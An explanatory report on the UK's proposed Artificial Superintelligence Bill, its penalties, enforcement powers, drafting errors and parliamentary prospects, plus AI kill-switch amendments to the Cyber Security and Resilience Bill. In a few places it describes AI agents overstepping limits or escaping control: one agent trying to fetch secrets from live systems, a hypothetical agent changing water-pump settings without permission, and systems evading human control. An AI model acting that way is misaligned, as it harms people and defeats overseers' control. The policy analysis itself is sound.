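The maximum fine for a company would be £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above £180 million, so one with a turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £100 million. A start-up with a turnover of £5 million could still be fined up to £18 million, more than three times its turnover. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same two figures for civil penalties that a regulator imposes, whereas the bill's fines would be criminal.

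If the offence continues, the court may add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of £1 billion, that is about £137,000 a day, or £50 million over a year. The court must also order the company to forfeit relevant model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), data, code and hardware, and must normally order their destruction. A laboratory that had spent years on a model could lose more money from this than from the fine.

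The draft does not explain how to measure turnover in a group of companies. A British subsidiary is a separate legal person from its foreign parent and may have a much smaller turnover. Prosecutors could probably charge the parent as well, because clause 38 extends the offences to anyone who directs, controls or materially influences prohibited work in the UK.

Clause 22 would also make individuals, including employees, guilty of a company's offence if they were partly responsible for it or took part in the activities behind it. To escape liability, an engineer would have to prove that she did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A judge sentencing her would have to consider how senior she was and how much control she had. The Home Secretary would have six months to set up schemes that protect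 whistleblowers and reduce the liability of people who report their own accidents.

The penalties for lesser breaches are lighter. Concealing information, obstructing an inspector or ignoring an emergency direction could lead to up to two years in prison. Failing to take the prescribed precautions carries only a fine, at a level ministers would set. A compute supplier that fails in its duties faces a civil penalty.

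### A coding model in London

Suppose the bill has become law, the Home Secretary has made the necessary regulations, and a laboratory in London trains a general coding model to help customers write and repair software. The laboratory's previous model could break into 10 of 100 test networks without human help, and the new one can break into 40. This increase was an unintended result of the model getting better at understanding code, including the flaws in it.

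The rise from 10 to 40 would very likely be a material improvement in cybersecurity attack capability. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would see it as a meaningful increase.

A charge of intentional development would probably fail, since the laboratory designed its work to improve programming. The charge would be much stronger if the staff had trained the model on hacking exercises, even for a good reason such as helping banks test their defences. Clause 7 treats work designed to improve hacking ability as facilitating an ASI system, and a beneficial purpose is no defence.

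Recklessness is the greater legal risk for the laboratory as first described. Because its work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume a substantial risk of facilitating an ASI system. The prosecution would then check whether the laboratory had followed the official precautions. If it had breached them by leaving a large collection of hacking tutorials in the training data, and this had helped cause the improvement, the breach would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The breach would also be an offence under clause 13.

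If the laboratory had followed every rule, considered the risk carefully and stopped to investigate when the test results came in, it would have a good defence to the charge of recklessness, since a reasonable developer might have done the same. But if it had let its previous model choose the new one's training tasks without a person's approval at each important stage, it could still face a charge under clause 14, however well it had managed the hacking risk.

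To prove recklessness, the prosecution would not have to show that the new model or its successor could overcome the police. Only a charge of deploying or operating an ASI system would require proof that one existed. The laboratory could raise superintelligence in its defence by arguing that a model which breaks into 40 test networks is still nowhere near a threat to the state. The court would consider that argument only if a defendant can rebut the presumption of substantial risk. The draft expressly allows contrary evidence about the breach of precautions but has no such provision for the presumption of risk. A court would probably allow contrary evidence about risk too, because judges try to read criminal statutes consistently with the presumption of innocence.

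In practice, the bill would regulate dangerous skills as well as ban superintelligence, so a developer could commit a serious offence with a model that nobody would call superintelligent. Supporters can reasonably reply that a law that waited for proof of superintelligence would be useless, because by then a system able to overcome the police would already exist. That is a good reason to intervene early, but it does not by itself justify the same maximum sentence for developing a model with dangerous skills as for developing superintelligence.

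### Inspections, suspensions and emergency directions

Clause 25 would let the Home Secretary order a "challenge inspection" of business premises without waiting for a conviction, and the draft does not require a warrant. The inspector could examine records, copy data and operate the AI systems. The inspector could also forbid staff to watch an official test or keep its detailed results, because a company that knew the questions might train a model to pass. Reasonable suspicion of an offence is one ground for an inspection, but a developer with obligations under clause 13 could be inspected without any suspicion.

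A suspension notice under clause 26 would order someone to stop an activity or stop using particular equipment. The Home Secretary could issue one only if they reasonably believed that the person had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to an ASI system. The notice must specify a period, but the draft sets no maximum. Clause 27 adds a power to order people to preserve data and equipment as possible evidence.

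Clause 29 allows emergency directions when a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to UK security, even if there has been no breach. In the London example, the Home Secretary could tell a compliant laboratory to restrict its coding model or stop training the next one. A direction lasts up to six months. Ministers can renew it as often as they like, but each time they must review the evidence and explain the renewal to Parliament. They must also consider whether a less restrictive measure would work.

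The Home Secretary could delegate these enforcement powers to another public authority, but the draft does not name one. Whether AISI could do the job depends partly on how well it can measure the four skills.

### Work done abroad

Clause 38 limits the offences to activities carried out in the United Kingdom. Work done wholly abroad is not an offence, even if a British citizen does it or a British company pays for it. Activities count as taking place in the UK if a "substantial part" of their technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there.

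If a team in London designs a training run, starts it on servers in Virginia, watches the results and adjusts the settings, all the computation happens in the United States. But the technical and operational steps happen largely in London, so the law would probably cover the team. Its lawyers could argue that a court should judge the steps as a whole, and that computation dominates because it accounts for most of the cost. That argument is difficult because the clause joins its list with "or", and because the team's decisions are, on almost any view, a substantial part of any training run.

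If engineers in California design and supervise the run and a London executive only approves the budget, the executive would probably not commit an offence. Her approval is an organisational step, but it is hard to call it a substantial part of the activity. Clause 38 mentions funding decisions as evidence that someone directed or influenced the work, but it concerns influence over activities in the UK, and these take place in California. An American executive who directed a London team could commit an offence, though British authorities would have to get her into court.

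A laboratory could therefore avoid the rule simply by moving its research team as well as its computing to another country, where its former London staff could legally do the same work. Extending the offences to British citizens and companies abroad would reduce this incentive to move, but would not bind foreign developers. Mynet quotes Miotti as accepting that a national law cannot stop others from developing superintelligence elsewhere, and that only agreements between countries can.

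### The duty to seek a treaty

Clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement that prohibits ASI systems worldwide and restricts their precursors. The agreement should provide for verification and inspection, allow other countries to join later, and let its members take measures to persuade those that stay out. Clause 33 would require the UK to convene or co-convene at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year and to work with its Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Ministers would report to Parliament annually and would have to include their negotiating objectives in the first report.

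A court could rule that ministers had failed to hold a meeting, but it could not make another government agree to anything. Sobel admitted in PoliticsHome that the bill might not produce an agreement on its own. The domestic ban would begin three months after Royal Assent regardless of the negotiations, and would remain in force if they failed. Someone who supports only a global prohibition could therefore agree with clause 32 and still oppose the rest of the bill.

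Clause 34 requires plans for the emergence of an ASI system in the UK or abroad, in case prevention fails, and an exercise every six months. The plans must coordinate the armed forces, intelligence services and police, all of which an ASI system can by definition overcome. The plans would probably be most useful earlier, when a precursor skill was becoming dangerous but the authorities could still control the system.

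### Vagueness, breadth and ministerial discretion

Published legal comment on the bill has been brief. Mondaq points out that the bill defines superintelligence even though AI has no universally accepted definition. Ministers, including Kanishka Narayan in a written answer on Parallel Parliament, have acknowledged the uncertainty around superintelligence. This is a particular problem for a criminal offence, because Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will be able to subvert an intelligence service.

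ControlAI's drafters avoided part of this difficulty by defining an ASI system by its outcomes, as another Mondaq briefing notes, so a court would not have to decide what intelligence is or whether a machine has it. For the precursor skills, the draft relies on expert judgement and lets ministers set test methods and thresholds. But those thresholds would not be conclusive evidence, so a laboratory that stayed below one could not be sure it was acting legally. Read strictly, the test for a "material" improvement applies only to clause 13, although clauses 7 and 8 use the same word for offences that carry a life sentence. ControlAI could remove much of the doubt by applying one definition of "material" throughout the bill and giving developers a protected range below the thresholds.

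The bill's breadth is harder to fix. ControlAI calls its proposal a "surgical AI Bill", and Miotti says it aims to stop "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that no human can control, but the precursor clauses cover much more than such swarms. For example, a start-up that sells automated security testing has to improve its product's ability to break into systems, and an autonomous trading program may be able to earn enough money to buy infrastructure. High-risk technology includes vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", which could cover an AI system that designed military drones, and the draft has no exemption for defence.

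The drafters' main answer is that official precautions must be proportionate to the risk and restrict no more than the identified dangers require. This should protect most businesses from excessive compliance work, but it does not limit the offence of intentionally improving a precursor skill, which is the offence that would affect the security start-up. An exemption for authorised security testing would help, as would a requirement to prove that the improvement brought an ASI system materially closer. That requirement would make the law fairer to developers but prosecutions harder.

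The draft also gives the Home Secretary a great deal of power, which a cautious minister could use to halt valuable research for years. The Home Secretary would decide which suppliers to regulate, what precautions developers must take and when to stop their work, and could add new precursors to the list. A company could not appeal to a tribunal against a suspension notice and would have to seek judicial review, in which a judge normally considers whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the decision was right.

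To limit this discretion, the drafters included the precautionary assessment, a six-month limit on each emergency direction and a requirement to give reasons for a suspension. Both Houses of Parliament would also have to approve any new precursor skill under the affirmative procedure. Most other regulations would follow the negative procedure, under which they stand unless either House votes against them, which rarely happens. These safeguards place real limits on emergency directions and new skills but constrain suspension notices much less. A maximum period for suspensions and a right of appeal would be simple to add.

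The government objects to the approach as a whole and told Stan that the bill was not the right one. Mondaq sees a general British preference for measured, internationally coordinated action over prescriptive controls, so better drafting alone would be unlikely to persuade ministers.

### Cross-references that do not match

Several clauses in the May draft refer to the wrong provisions. Some of these errors are cosmetic, but others would change the law's effect if Parliament passed the draft unchanged.

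| Clause | What it refers to | Probable intention | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Subsection (3), which is itself | Subsection (2), on automated AI research | The definition of "material autonomy" refers to itself |
| 6(5) | Regulations under subsection (5), which gives no power to make any | Subsection (4), on adding accelerants | New accelerants might not need a vote in both Houses |
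| 18 and 25(2)(b) | Section 14(1) | Section 14, which has no subsections | Little, as the meaning is clear |
| 20(1) | An offence under section 13(7), which is a minister's duty to review | Section 13(9) | The fine for ignoring precautions has no offence attached |
| 25(2)(a) | A duty under section 12(9), which is a minister's power | Probably section 12(10), on reporting suspicions | The ground for inspecting suppliers is unclear |
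| 34(3)(a) | A definition in section 36 | Section 35(8) | The review period has no definition where the reader is told to look |

The mistakes in clause 6 seem to come from one numbering error. The sentence requiring the Home Secretary to list automated AI research appears as paragraph (c) of subsection (1) when it should be subsection (2), so the later numbers no longer match.

Clause 24 gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, which deals with enforcement. The offences of building an ASI system and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the clause would protect an engineer who had obstructed an inspector but not one who had worked on the prohibited system she was reporting. A committee of MPs could correct this error and the others with short amendments.

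## The bill's chances as backbench legislation

A committee can correct the draft only if MPs first approve the bill at second reading, and they are unlikely to get the chance to vote on it. Ministers oppose the bill, and Sobel introduced it by a procedure that gave it no priority for debating time.

### How Sobel introduced the bill

MPs who are not ministers can introduce a bill in the Commons in three ways.

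| Route | How an MP gets it | What the MP gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | A draw near the start of each session picks 20 MPs | First choice of the Fridays set aside for these bills |
| Ten-minute rule | The MP claims a slot on a Tuesday or Wednesday | A short speech before the day's main business, but no priority afterwards |
| Presentation | The MP gives notice and the clerk reads out the title | Neither a speech nor priority |

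Sobel sought permission to introduce his bill under the ten-minute rule. His motion on 8 September came after Treasury questions, an urgent question and ministerial statements, and before the Health Bill, according to UK Parliament. This is a good time of day for publicity because MPs and journalists are already in the building for other business. Another MP may speak against the motion and force a vote on it. The Commons let Sobel introduce his bill, but MPs often give that permission to bills they would later oppose. Parliament lists it as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI includes the word "Security" in the name.

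A place in the ballot would have been far more useful, but the draw was months earlier. One winner, the Liberal Democrat Andrew George, already had his bill before the Commons in June (UK Parliament, *Homes and Planning Bill*, 2026). OpenAI did not disclose the attack on Hugging Face until July. An MP who wanted to respond to that summer's incidents with a new bill therefore had only the two weaker routes.

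### What happened on 13 November

The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November 2026. Commons rules normally set aside 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills, and MPs sit from 9.30am to 2.30pm on each. In late October, UK Parliament listed 28 bills on the agenda for 13 November, with Sobel's 12th.

To reach the superintelligence bill, MPs would have had to spend no more than about 27 minutes on each of the 11 earlier bills. George's bill on housing and planning came first, and a single contested bill can fill most of a Friday. Five of the other ten belonged to Christopher Chope, the Conservative MP for Christchurch. He had 13 bills on the list altogether, on subjects including inflation targets, dangerous dogs and the privatisation of the BBC. MPs can present as many bills as they like, which is one reason the queue is so long.

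At 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs have not reached. A bill then passes its second reading without debate unless at least one MP shouts "Object". The MP need not give a reason. A government whip, one of the MPs who organise the governing party's votes, usually objects to bills that ministers do not support. The sponsor of a blocked bill can name another Friday for its second reading.

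Westminster Brief's *Business without debate* reproduces Hansard for a Friday in the summer of 2025 when MPs blocked one bill after another in this way, including the Bank of England (Inflation Targets) Bill. A bill with the same title was on the list for 13 November 2026, two places ahead of Sobel's. Westminster Brief also reports that the Multi-Storey Car Parks (Safety) Bill met the same objection on another Friday in 2025. That bill was back on the list in November 2026 too. MPs can reintroduce bills for years without getting a debate.

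The agenda does not show what MPs did with Sobel's bill on the day. With 11 bills ahead of it, the bill almost certainly did not get a debate. Ben Lake's debate six days later was billed as the chamber's first on advanced AI, which also suggests that MPs had not debated the bill. Most likely an MP objected to it, or Sobel put it off to a later Friday. Either way, it was probably still waiting for its second reading on 4 December. It can stay in the queue until the session ends, unless Sobel withdraws it.

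A new date would not help much. In August, before Sobel had introduced his bill, Parliament already listed five bills for 27 November and ten for 4 December. On the later Fridays of a session, bills that have been through committee also take precedence over those awaiting a second reading.

The next session's ballot offers ControlAI a better chance of a proper debate. If its 44 supporters in the Commons entered the draw at the same rate as other MPs, one or two of them would be among the 20 winners on average. The top seven normally get the first slot on a Friday, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one supporter would be among them. That supporter would still have to choose this bill over every other cause that campaigners bring to ballot winners.

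### What a debate would require

Even if Sobel's bill came first on a Friday, its opponents could talk it out by speaking until 2.30pm, when the debate stops without a vote and the bill loses its place. To prevent this, a supporter can propose the closure, a motion to end the debate and vote at once. If the Speaker allows the motion, it needs a majority, with at least 100 MPs voting in favour. If all 44 of ControlAI's supporters attended, they would still need 56 more MPs to join them on a day when many are usually in their constituencies.

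A backbench bill can run out of time even with many supporters, as Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill did with 192 supportive MPs. MPs began debating it on 24 January 2025 but did not reach a decision. According to Westminster Brief, MPs objected to resuming the debate when the bill came up again that summer, and its next date became 29 May 2026. The session ended a month before that, on 29 April, so the bill fell.

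A bill that passes its second reading can still stall for lack of a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. In December 2017 MPs gave a second reading to a Labour backbencher's bill on constituency boundaries, but the government declined to propose a money resolution, so the bill's committee met repeatedly without being able to consider any of its clauses.

### How much government support matters

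Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament* gives a rough idea of how few backbench bills get past second reading. In August 2025, a little over a year into the session, 185 private members' bills that had started in the Commons were still at the initial stages. One was in committee after passing its second reading, and at least one other had reached report stage. These figures are not a success rate, because they combine all three routes and some of the 185 bills may have advanced later. By contrast, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading.

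A bill's chances also depend heavily on its route through Parliament. Parallel Parliament says ballot bills are often the only private members' bills that get a chance to progress. A ten-minute-rule bill has little chance unless MPs consent unanimously or the government decides to support it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Access to Finance for Women in Business* (2025). In practice these two conditions are almost the same, since a single government whip can prevent unanimous consent.

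Even the ten-minute rule, a weak route for legislation, can produce a law when ministers are in favour. In 2018 the Conservative MP Theresa Villiers used it to introduce a bill that let national museums go on returning art looted during the Nazi era. The government supported the bill, and it became law in 2019. But it was very short and extended an existing power that few people disliked, whereas ControlAI's draft has 42 clauses and creates offences that carry life imprisonment.

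The government rejected Sobel's bill before he made his speech. In a report published earlier that day, Figueiredo quoted the government's view that a ban was not the "right approach". A week later, after the letter to Burnham, Stan found that the government's position had not changed.

Ministers objected to this bill while considering narrower measures, and did not say that superintelligence was harmless or that no new law was needed. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. That disagreement gives ministers a good reason to keep a backbencher from settling the policy for them, even if the bill's supporters see it as an opening. Blocking his bill also has almost no downside for ministers.

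### The assisted dying bills

The campaign to legalise assisted dying shows how hard it is to pass a major backbench bill even when the government does not oppose it. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, came first in the 2024 ballot. Her bill would have allowed adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live to get medical help to end their lives, if two doctors and an expert panel approved.

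Her place in the ballot gave the bill a full Friday for its second reading. The Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2024) led with the debate in a week that also included the Finance Bill. The government stayed neutral, and the parties did not tell their MPs how to vote. Ministers also proposed the money resolution, which a hostile government would have withheld.

The Commons passed the bill in June 2025. Peers then tabled more than 1,200 amendments, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*. They received extra days to debate them but had not finished when the session ended. Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, then reintroduced the bill, and the Commons rejected it on 11 September 2026, three days after Sobel introduced his bill.

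| Commons vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Leadbeater's bill, second reading, 29 November 2024 | 330 | 275 |
| Leadbeater's bill, third reading, 20 June 2025 | 314 | 291 |
| Edwards's bill, second reading, 11 September 2026 | 270 | 286 |

Between the last two votes, the number of MPs in favour fell by 44 and the number against fell by five. The bill lost mainly because its support shrank, and the long delay gave MPs time to reconsider. Christianity Daily's *UK MPs Reverse Course, Reject Assisted Suicide Bill* quotes the Labour MP Janet Daby, who had voted for the earlier bill and said her conscience was "not at peace" afterwards. It also reports that Burnham supported the principle but wanted to improve palliative care first. According to The Straits Times, he did not vote because he did not want to influence the result.

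If the Commons had passed the bill again, its supporters might have been able to use the Parliament Acts to override the Lords. Those Acts also apply to private members' bills, but only if the second bill is essentially the same as the first. The Straits Times calls the two bills identical, but Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Falls At Second Reading* (2026) refers to "key changes". The Mondaq article predicts that the debate will continue, through either another private member's bill or government legislation.

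Sobel's bill lacks the advantages Leadbeater's had. It has no ballot place and far fewer declared supporters, and the government opposes it. If ministers changed their minds, though, a ban might well meet less resistance in the Commons than assisted dying did. Assisted dying divides MPs on a matter of conscience, and well-organised groups campaigned against it for years, whereas no comparable movement has yet formed in Britain to defend the right to build superintelligence.

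The Lords could still delay the bill. No one there has the Commons Speaker's power to select which amendments are debated, so a determined minority of peers can use up a lot of time. They would find plenty to amend in a long bill that gives the Home Secretary wide powers over private companies.

### Lord Holmes's AI bills

A peer can also start a private member's bill in the Lords, where it is easier to get a debate. But the bill then has to compete for the same Fridays in the Commons as MPs' bills. Lord Holmes has tried this twice with a bill to regulate AI in general. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators but would not ban superintelligence.

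He introduced the first version in November 2023. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but Parliament closed for the general election before MPs could debate it. The second version had its first reading on 4 March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage, so it would have fallen when the session ended in April 2026.

Holmes has since made his case without a bill. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) argued that there were economic, social and psychological reasons to legislate, and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Parallel Parliament records his Lords debate of 4 June as a question for short debate, which ends without a vote.

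Holmes's proposal is much milder than Sobel's, and Labour had promised some binding rules, yet two years of effort under this government have not produced an Act. That suggests making the ASI Security Bill more moderate would not be enough to pass it. Ministers would also have to want a backbencher's AI law or decide to write their own.

### What a bill can achieve without passing

A blocked bill sometimes becomes law in another form. In June 2018 Chope objected to a bill from the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse that would have made "upskirting", or secretly taking photographs under someone's clothes, a specific offence. After a public outcry, the government introduced its own bill within a week, and it became law in 2019. Ministers already supported Hobhouse's proposal and only had to find parliamentary time for it, whereas they would have to change their policy before introducing a superintelligence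 ban.

Sobel never claimed that his bill was likely to pass. He said its purpose was to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". In ControlAI's longer plan, a British ban is the "first step toward an international agreement". By those standards, a bill could be worth introducing even if it is never debated.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered the bill in TIME, alongside the American proposals, on the day Sobel introduced it. The bill also gave the politicians who wrote to Burnham that week a specific measure to support. Mondaq considers it arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK so far, despite its poor prospects. It ranks that high partly because Parliament has done so little on the subject.

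The bill also made ministers say whether they would support a ban, a question they had not addressed when Lake proposed a prohibition nine months earlier. They said no, but campaigners now have a stated position to argue against.

Evidence that the bill changed policy is much weaker. Burnham's warning to the Liaison Committee on 30 November raised the same concerns as Sobel had, and he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But 10 Downing Street attributes the warning to his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI laboratories. Its statement also mentions a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions but does not credit the bill. Burnham might have reached the same view without Sobel's speech. A government bill that borrowed one of ControlAI's provisions, such as the register of compute customers, would be stronger evidence of influence.

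## AI amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Amending a government bill avoids the shortage of time that held up Sobel's bill. In 2026 MPs and peers tried this with the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. Sobel proposed a kill switch in the Commons in June, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed another in the Lords in September. Neither appears to have got into the bill. In October the government proposed its own AI clause, which deals with incidents after they happen.

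### What the bill does for essential services

The bill updates the UK's only cross-sector cyber security law, a set of 2018 regulations inherited from the European Union. These regulations require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to protect their computer systems. Under the bill, these providers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher penalties if they did not, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

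The bill also extends the rules to more businesses. A minister told the Lords that these include data centres above a certain size, large and medium-sized companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances (Westminster Brief reproduces the speech). Regulators could deal with "critical suppliers", meaning those an essential service depends on.

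Much of the detail would come later, because Part 3 of the bill lets ministers make further security rules by regulation and bring new sectors under them. Part 4 lets ministers give directions to regulated businesses in the interests of national security. A minister might be able to use Part 4 to make a large data centre disconnect a dangerous AI system, but the centre would not necessarily have the equipment or procedures to do it quickly.

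At committee stage in February 2026, Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, proposed requiring companies that report an incident to state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to their sector. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that he wanted this to include failures stopped before they did any harm. The government took up the question of such near misses eight months later.

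### Sobel's kill switch

Sobel worked with ControlAI on his amendment, new clause 12. Eleven other MPs signed it, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Seven were Labour and two were Conservatives, including George Freeman, a former science minister. The others were Ben Lake and Iqbal Mohamed.

The amendment would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers". It would not have required them to, so a reluctant government could have chosen not to create the powers. Once the regulations existed, the Secretary of State could have ordered the shutdown of a data centre, or only of an AI system inside it, during an "AI security or operational emergency".

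To declare such an emergency, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- a relevant computer network had suffered a security or operational compromise
- an AI system running in a data centre had caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national defence, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

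The AI system did not have to be acting by itself, so the power would also have covered a criminal gang using AI to attack the electricity grid.

The regulations would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure line to ministers and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would have been an offence, and ministers could have taken powers to close the premises or turn off the systems themselves.

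Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. An operator could have asked the High Court to cancel enforcement action taken over a suspected offence, or to award compensation. But it could have challenged the original shutdown order only through judicial review.

On 2 June Sobel told the Commons that the switch would also cover "the development of superintelligent AI that is utilising UK data centres". In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he added that ministers could use it when there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". His amendment was narrower. It required that a compromise had already happened, or reasonable grounds to think one had. It also applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services.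 Ministers could not have used the switch to stop a laboratory from training an unreleased superintelligent model in a British data centre. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have qualified either, if only the developer's staff had access to the models responsible.

The amendment mentioned superintelligence only as an example of a wider category, although ControlAI hoped it would be the first law anywhere to define the term. Its last line listed subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament, one of which was the development of AI systems that could threaten the country without human direction and evade control, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". No offence or shutdown power depended on that wording, so a court would probably never have had to decide whether a system was superintelligent. The amendment would have put the word into an Act of Parliament,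 which campaigners could have built on, but it would not have given a future ban a tested definition.

MPs debated new clause 12 at report stage on 16 June, along with amendments on food supply, elections and foreign technology. They then voted on three other proposals (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
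| Strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
| Register of foreign powers that threaten UK cyber security | 151 | 258 |
| Limits on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

The kill switch therefore fell without a vote of its own. MPs often avoid forcing votes they expect to lose heavily, and the Speaker also has a say in which amendments get one. Even in the closest vote that did take place, 43 MPs would have had to change sides for the government to lose, whereas only eight Labour MPs, including Sobel, had signed new clause 12. The Commons then gave the bill its third reading without a vote.

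### Lord Clement-Jones's version

The politics had changed by the time the Lords examined the bill in detail. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had found breaches of its own. In September Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch as a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, which drew on a BBC report. He wanted a democratically accountable way to "halt a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". The word "before" suggests that he wanted ministers to be able to act earlier than Sobel's text would allow. Like Sobel, he stressed that the power would be a last resort. The coverage focused on what the kill switch was for rather than on who would receive an order or what would happen if they ignored it.

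Clement-Jones also tabled an amendment with Baroness Kidron to test whether one of the bill's definitions should include AI products and services (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)). Another of his amendments referred to inspection and enforcement powers for AISI, which has no statutory powers.

Peers considered the bill in Grand Committee, which takes no votes. A single objection there blocks a change, so Clement-Jones could not have added a shutdown power against the government's wishes. He could have tried again at report stage, when peers can vote and the government has no majority. Accounts of the bill from late November mention the government's AI clause but no shutdown power, so he most likely withdrew his proposal or did not press it, though peers may have voted it down. If they had passed it, ministers could still have asked the Commons to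 remove it.

### Narayan's speech and the government's clause

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised greater protection against AI threats. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. He told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This was close to what supporters of a ban want companies to do, but he did not propose a law to enforce it.

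The announcement made firmer commitments on defence than on legislation. The government would expand pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own systems. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises the legislative part as a promise to "explore" strengthening parts of the cyber bill and to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Ministers would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

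Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and data, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting, which she called the most modest measure, might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffered an attack, not to the companies that made the AI. Her criticism was fair at the time, but became less so a week later, when the government tabled an amendment. The main question about the new clause was whether it would apply to AI developers.

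The amendment of 19 October deals with incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller writes in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC, that it lets the government gather information about them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the purpose is to understand how AI incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would follow the amendment with secondary legislation and consult the industry.

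Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance, and the agent changes the pump settings without permission. Staff cannot stop it until thousands of homes have lost their supply. The clause should let ministers find out what the agent did and why the company lost control of it, which might help them protect other water companies that use the same model. But if staff had stopped the agent before it reached the pumps, there would have been no incident, and Miller says that reporting such a near miss would be voluntary at most.

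Miller is chief technology officer of HelmGuard, which monitored its own AI agents and found one trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. The company's defences stopped it, so the event would not have counted. He also argues that "you can't lose oversight you never had", which would leave out a business that had never monitored its agents. A court might not read the words so literally, since an agent that nobody watches can still escape control. But Miller's broader complaint is persuasive. A law meant to help ministers learn from AI failures will miss many lessons that could be learned without harm if it covers only failures that cause damage.

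### Broad powers or information gathering

Other commentators thought the clause was much stronger. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. For instance, if an energy company used an American model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

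Smith considers this dangerous because Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for cyber defence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She fears that more regulation would make the delays worse. The figures predate this clause, so they cannot show its effect. A power that ministers use after an incident should delay a release less than a requirement for approval beforehand, but a company that expected demands for access to its models might still launch elsewhere first.

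Smith thinks the bill goes too far and Miller thinks it does not go far enough, so each has a reason to describe the clause as they do. Their accounts also differ less than they seem to, because Miller explains what triggers the power and what it is for, while Smith concentrates on what ministers might make a company do. Inspecting a developer or testing its model would be an obvious way to find out why an agent had escaped control. The government's stated purpose fits the narrower reading, but secondary legislation will determine how intrusive the power becomes.

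The clause probably creates a power to investigate, which could extend to a foreign developer through its British customers. Enforcing it would be harder. Ministers could pressure a company that wanted to keep selling to British hospitals and banks, but they would have little leverage over one that released an open model from abroad and had no business in the UK.

The disagreement has limited bearing on a superintelligence ban. Even on Smith's reading, a company would break the law by refusing an inspection or a test, but not by building a more capable model.

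### The November debate and the bill's status

The Lords added the clause, and MPs debated the bill again in late November. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said that AI was "putting a booster rocket" under the threat from criminals and hostile states. She asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. According to Miller, he said he might have to write to her.

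The minister's reply counts against both readings of the clause, because he should have had an example ready if it were either a carefully planned way to control foreign AI companies or a precise response to the summer's incidents. Ministers seem to have secured the power first and left much of its scope to be decided later. This is common in technology legislation, because regulations are quicker to change than an Act, but it means MPs approve a power without knowing much about how ministers will use it.

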